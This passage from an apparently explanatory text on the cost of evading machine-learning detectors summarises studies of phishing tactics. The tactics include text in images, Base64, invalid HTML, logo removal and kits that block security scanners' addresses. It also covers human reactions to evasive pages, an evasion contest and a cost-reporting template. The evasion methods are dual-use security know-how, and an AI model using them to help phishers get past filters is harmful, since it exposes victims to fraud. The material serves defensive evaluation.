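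Later studies of phishing also find mostly simple methods. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 47 per cent of 386 phishing emails put text inside an image, 31 per cent used Base64 (a standard way of encoding data as text) and 29 per cent contained invalid HTML. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that removing the logo defeats detectors that identify a brand by its logo.

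*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) studied 1,300 phishing kits, ready-made packages for building phishing sites. Most relied on known, straightforward techniques, and 126 of them contained nearly the same list of internet addresses to block. If a security company's scanner is on such a list, the classifier may never receive the page, so the attacker evades it without changing any features. Copying the list from another kit costs almost nothing. An evaluation that considers only changes to features would miss this option.

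For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients. The paper takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

A trick that takes little effort can still hurt the attacker if it makes victims suspicious. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of legitimate and phishing pages (*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, 2024). Half of them saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages altered to evade a detector. Three of the four laboratory alterations fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did, including a new background image, which changes a large part of the picture. The fourth, added typos, was easier to notice. People were also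 better at spotting real evasive pages, drawn from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected, than ordinary phishing pages.

The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual. Even so, the result suggests that some evasions leave the phisher with fewer victims, an effect that L_p distances don't measure. In the utility formula of Kireev and colleagues, losing victims would lower the gain g. If typos cost nothing to add but drive away a quarter of the victims, an attack that would have earned $8 earns $6.

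Counting queries can mislead in a similar way. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page, and the one with the fewest queries won:

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | 42 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | 12 |
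| 4th (probably automated) | 9,982 | not given |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but it took 42 days, longer than the third-place attack, and needed twice as many people. The winners said they had waited to see how other teams did, so that figure overstates their work. Even so, an attacker who pays for labour might well prefer the third-place attack. The automated attack used the most queries and probably little human effort. Yet of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

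A deployed classifier is often one part of a larger system. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which check for automation, illegitimate access to accounts, suspicious activity and prohibited content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. If every post must pass all four, a lower bound on the cost of evading one layer is also a lower bound for the whole system, but an upper bound doesn't carry over in the same way, because another layer may block the same post.

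Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may not immediately need models that resist adversarial examples, since other design choices can reduce the risk. Field evidence gives this some support. But attackers have little reason to use gradients while simple tricks such as blurring a logo still work, and their current behavior doesn't show what they would do if those tricks stopped working. An evaluator can compute the cost of evasion twice, first with the known tricks among the permitted changes and then without them. The second figure estimates the cost of evasion after the defender has blocked all the known tricks.

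### A reporting template

A report of an evasion cost needs enough detail for a reader to apply it to a different attacker. The last column fills in the template for the priced bot detector:

| Item | What to report | Bot detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function | unit, prices and where they came from | dollars; $4 for a, $1 for b; invented for the example |
| Permitted changes | what the attacker can do and what must stay valid | add whole units of a or b; no removals or bundles |
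| Attack and compute | method, version, settings, and number of runs or queries | uniform-cost search; rules out the six accounts that cost $4 or less |
| Both bounds | cheapest valid evasion found and highest proven lower bound | $5 and $5 |
| Unsolved cases | how many, their bounds, and how averages treat them | none |
| Sensitivity to prices | which plausible errors would change the result | $10 if b costs $2; still $5 if a costs anything from $2 up |

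The entry for compute matters because a lower cost may reflect a longer search rather than a better attack or a weaker classifier. Cinà and colleagues point out that papers introducing new attacks test them with different settings and different numbers of calls to the model.

A reader who thinks an account is worth only $4.50 to the operator can conclude from the last column that evasion isn't profitable. The entry for permitted changes shows what to check next, because the $2 bundle would lower the cost to $4.
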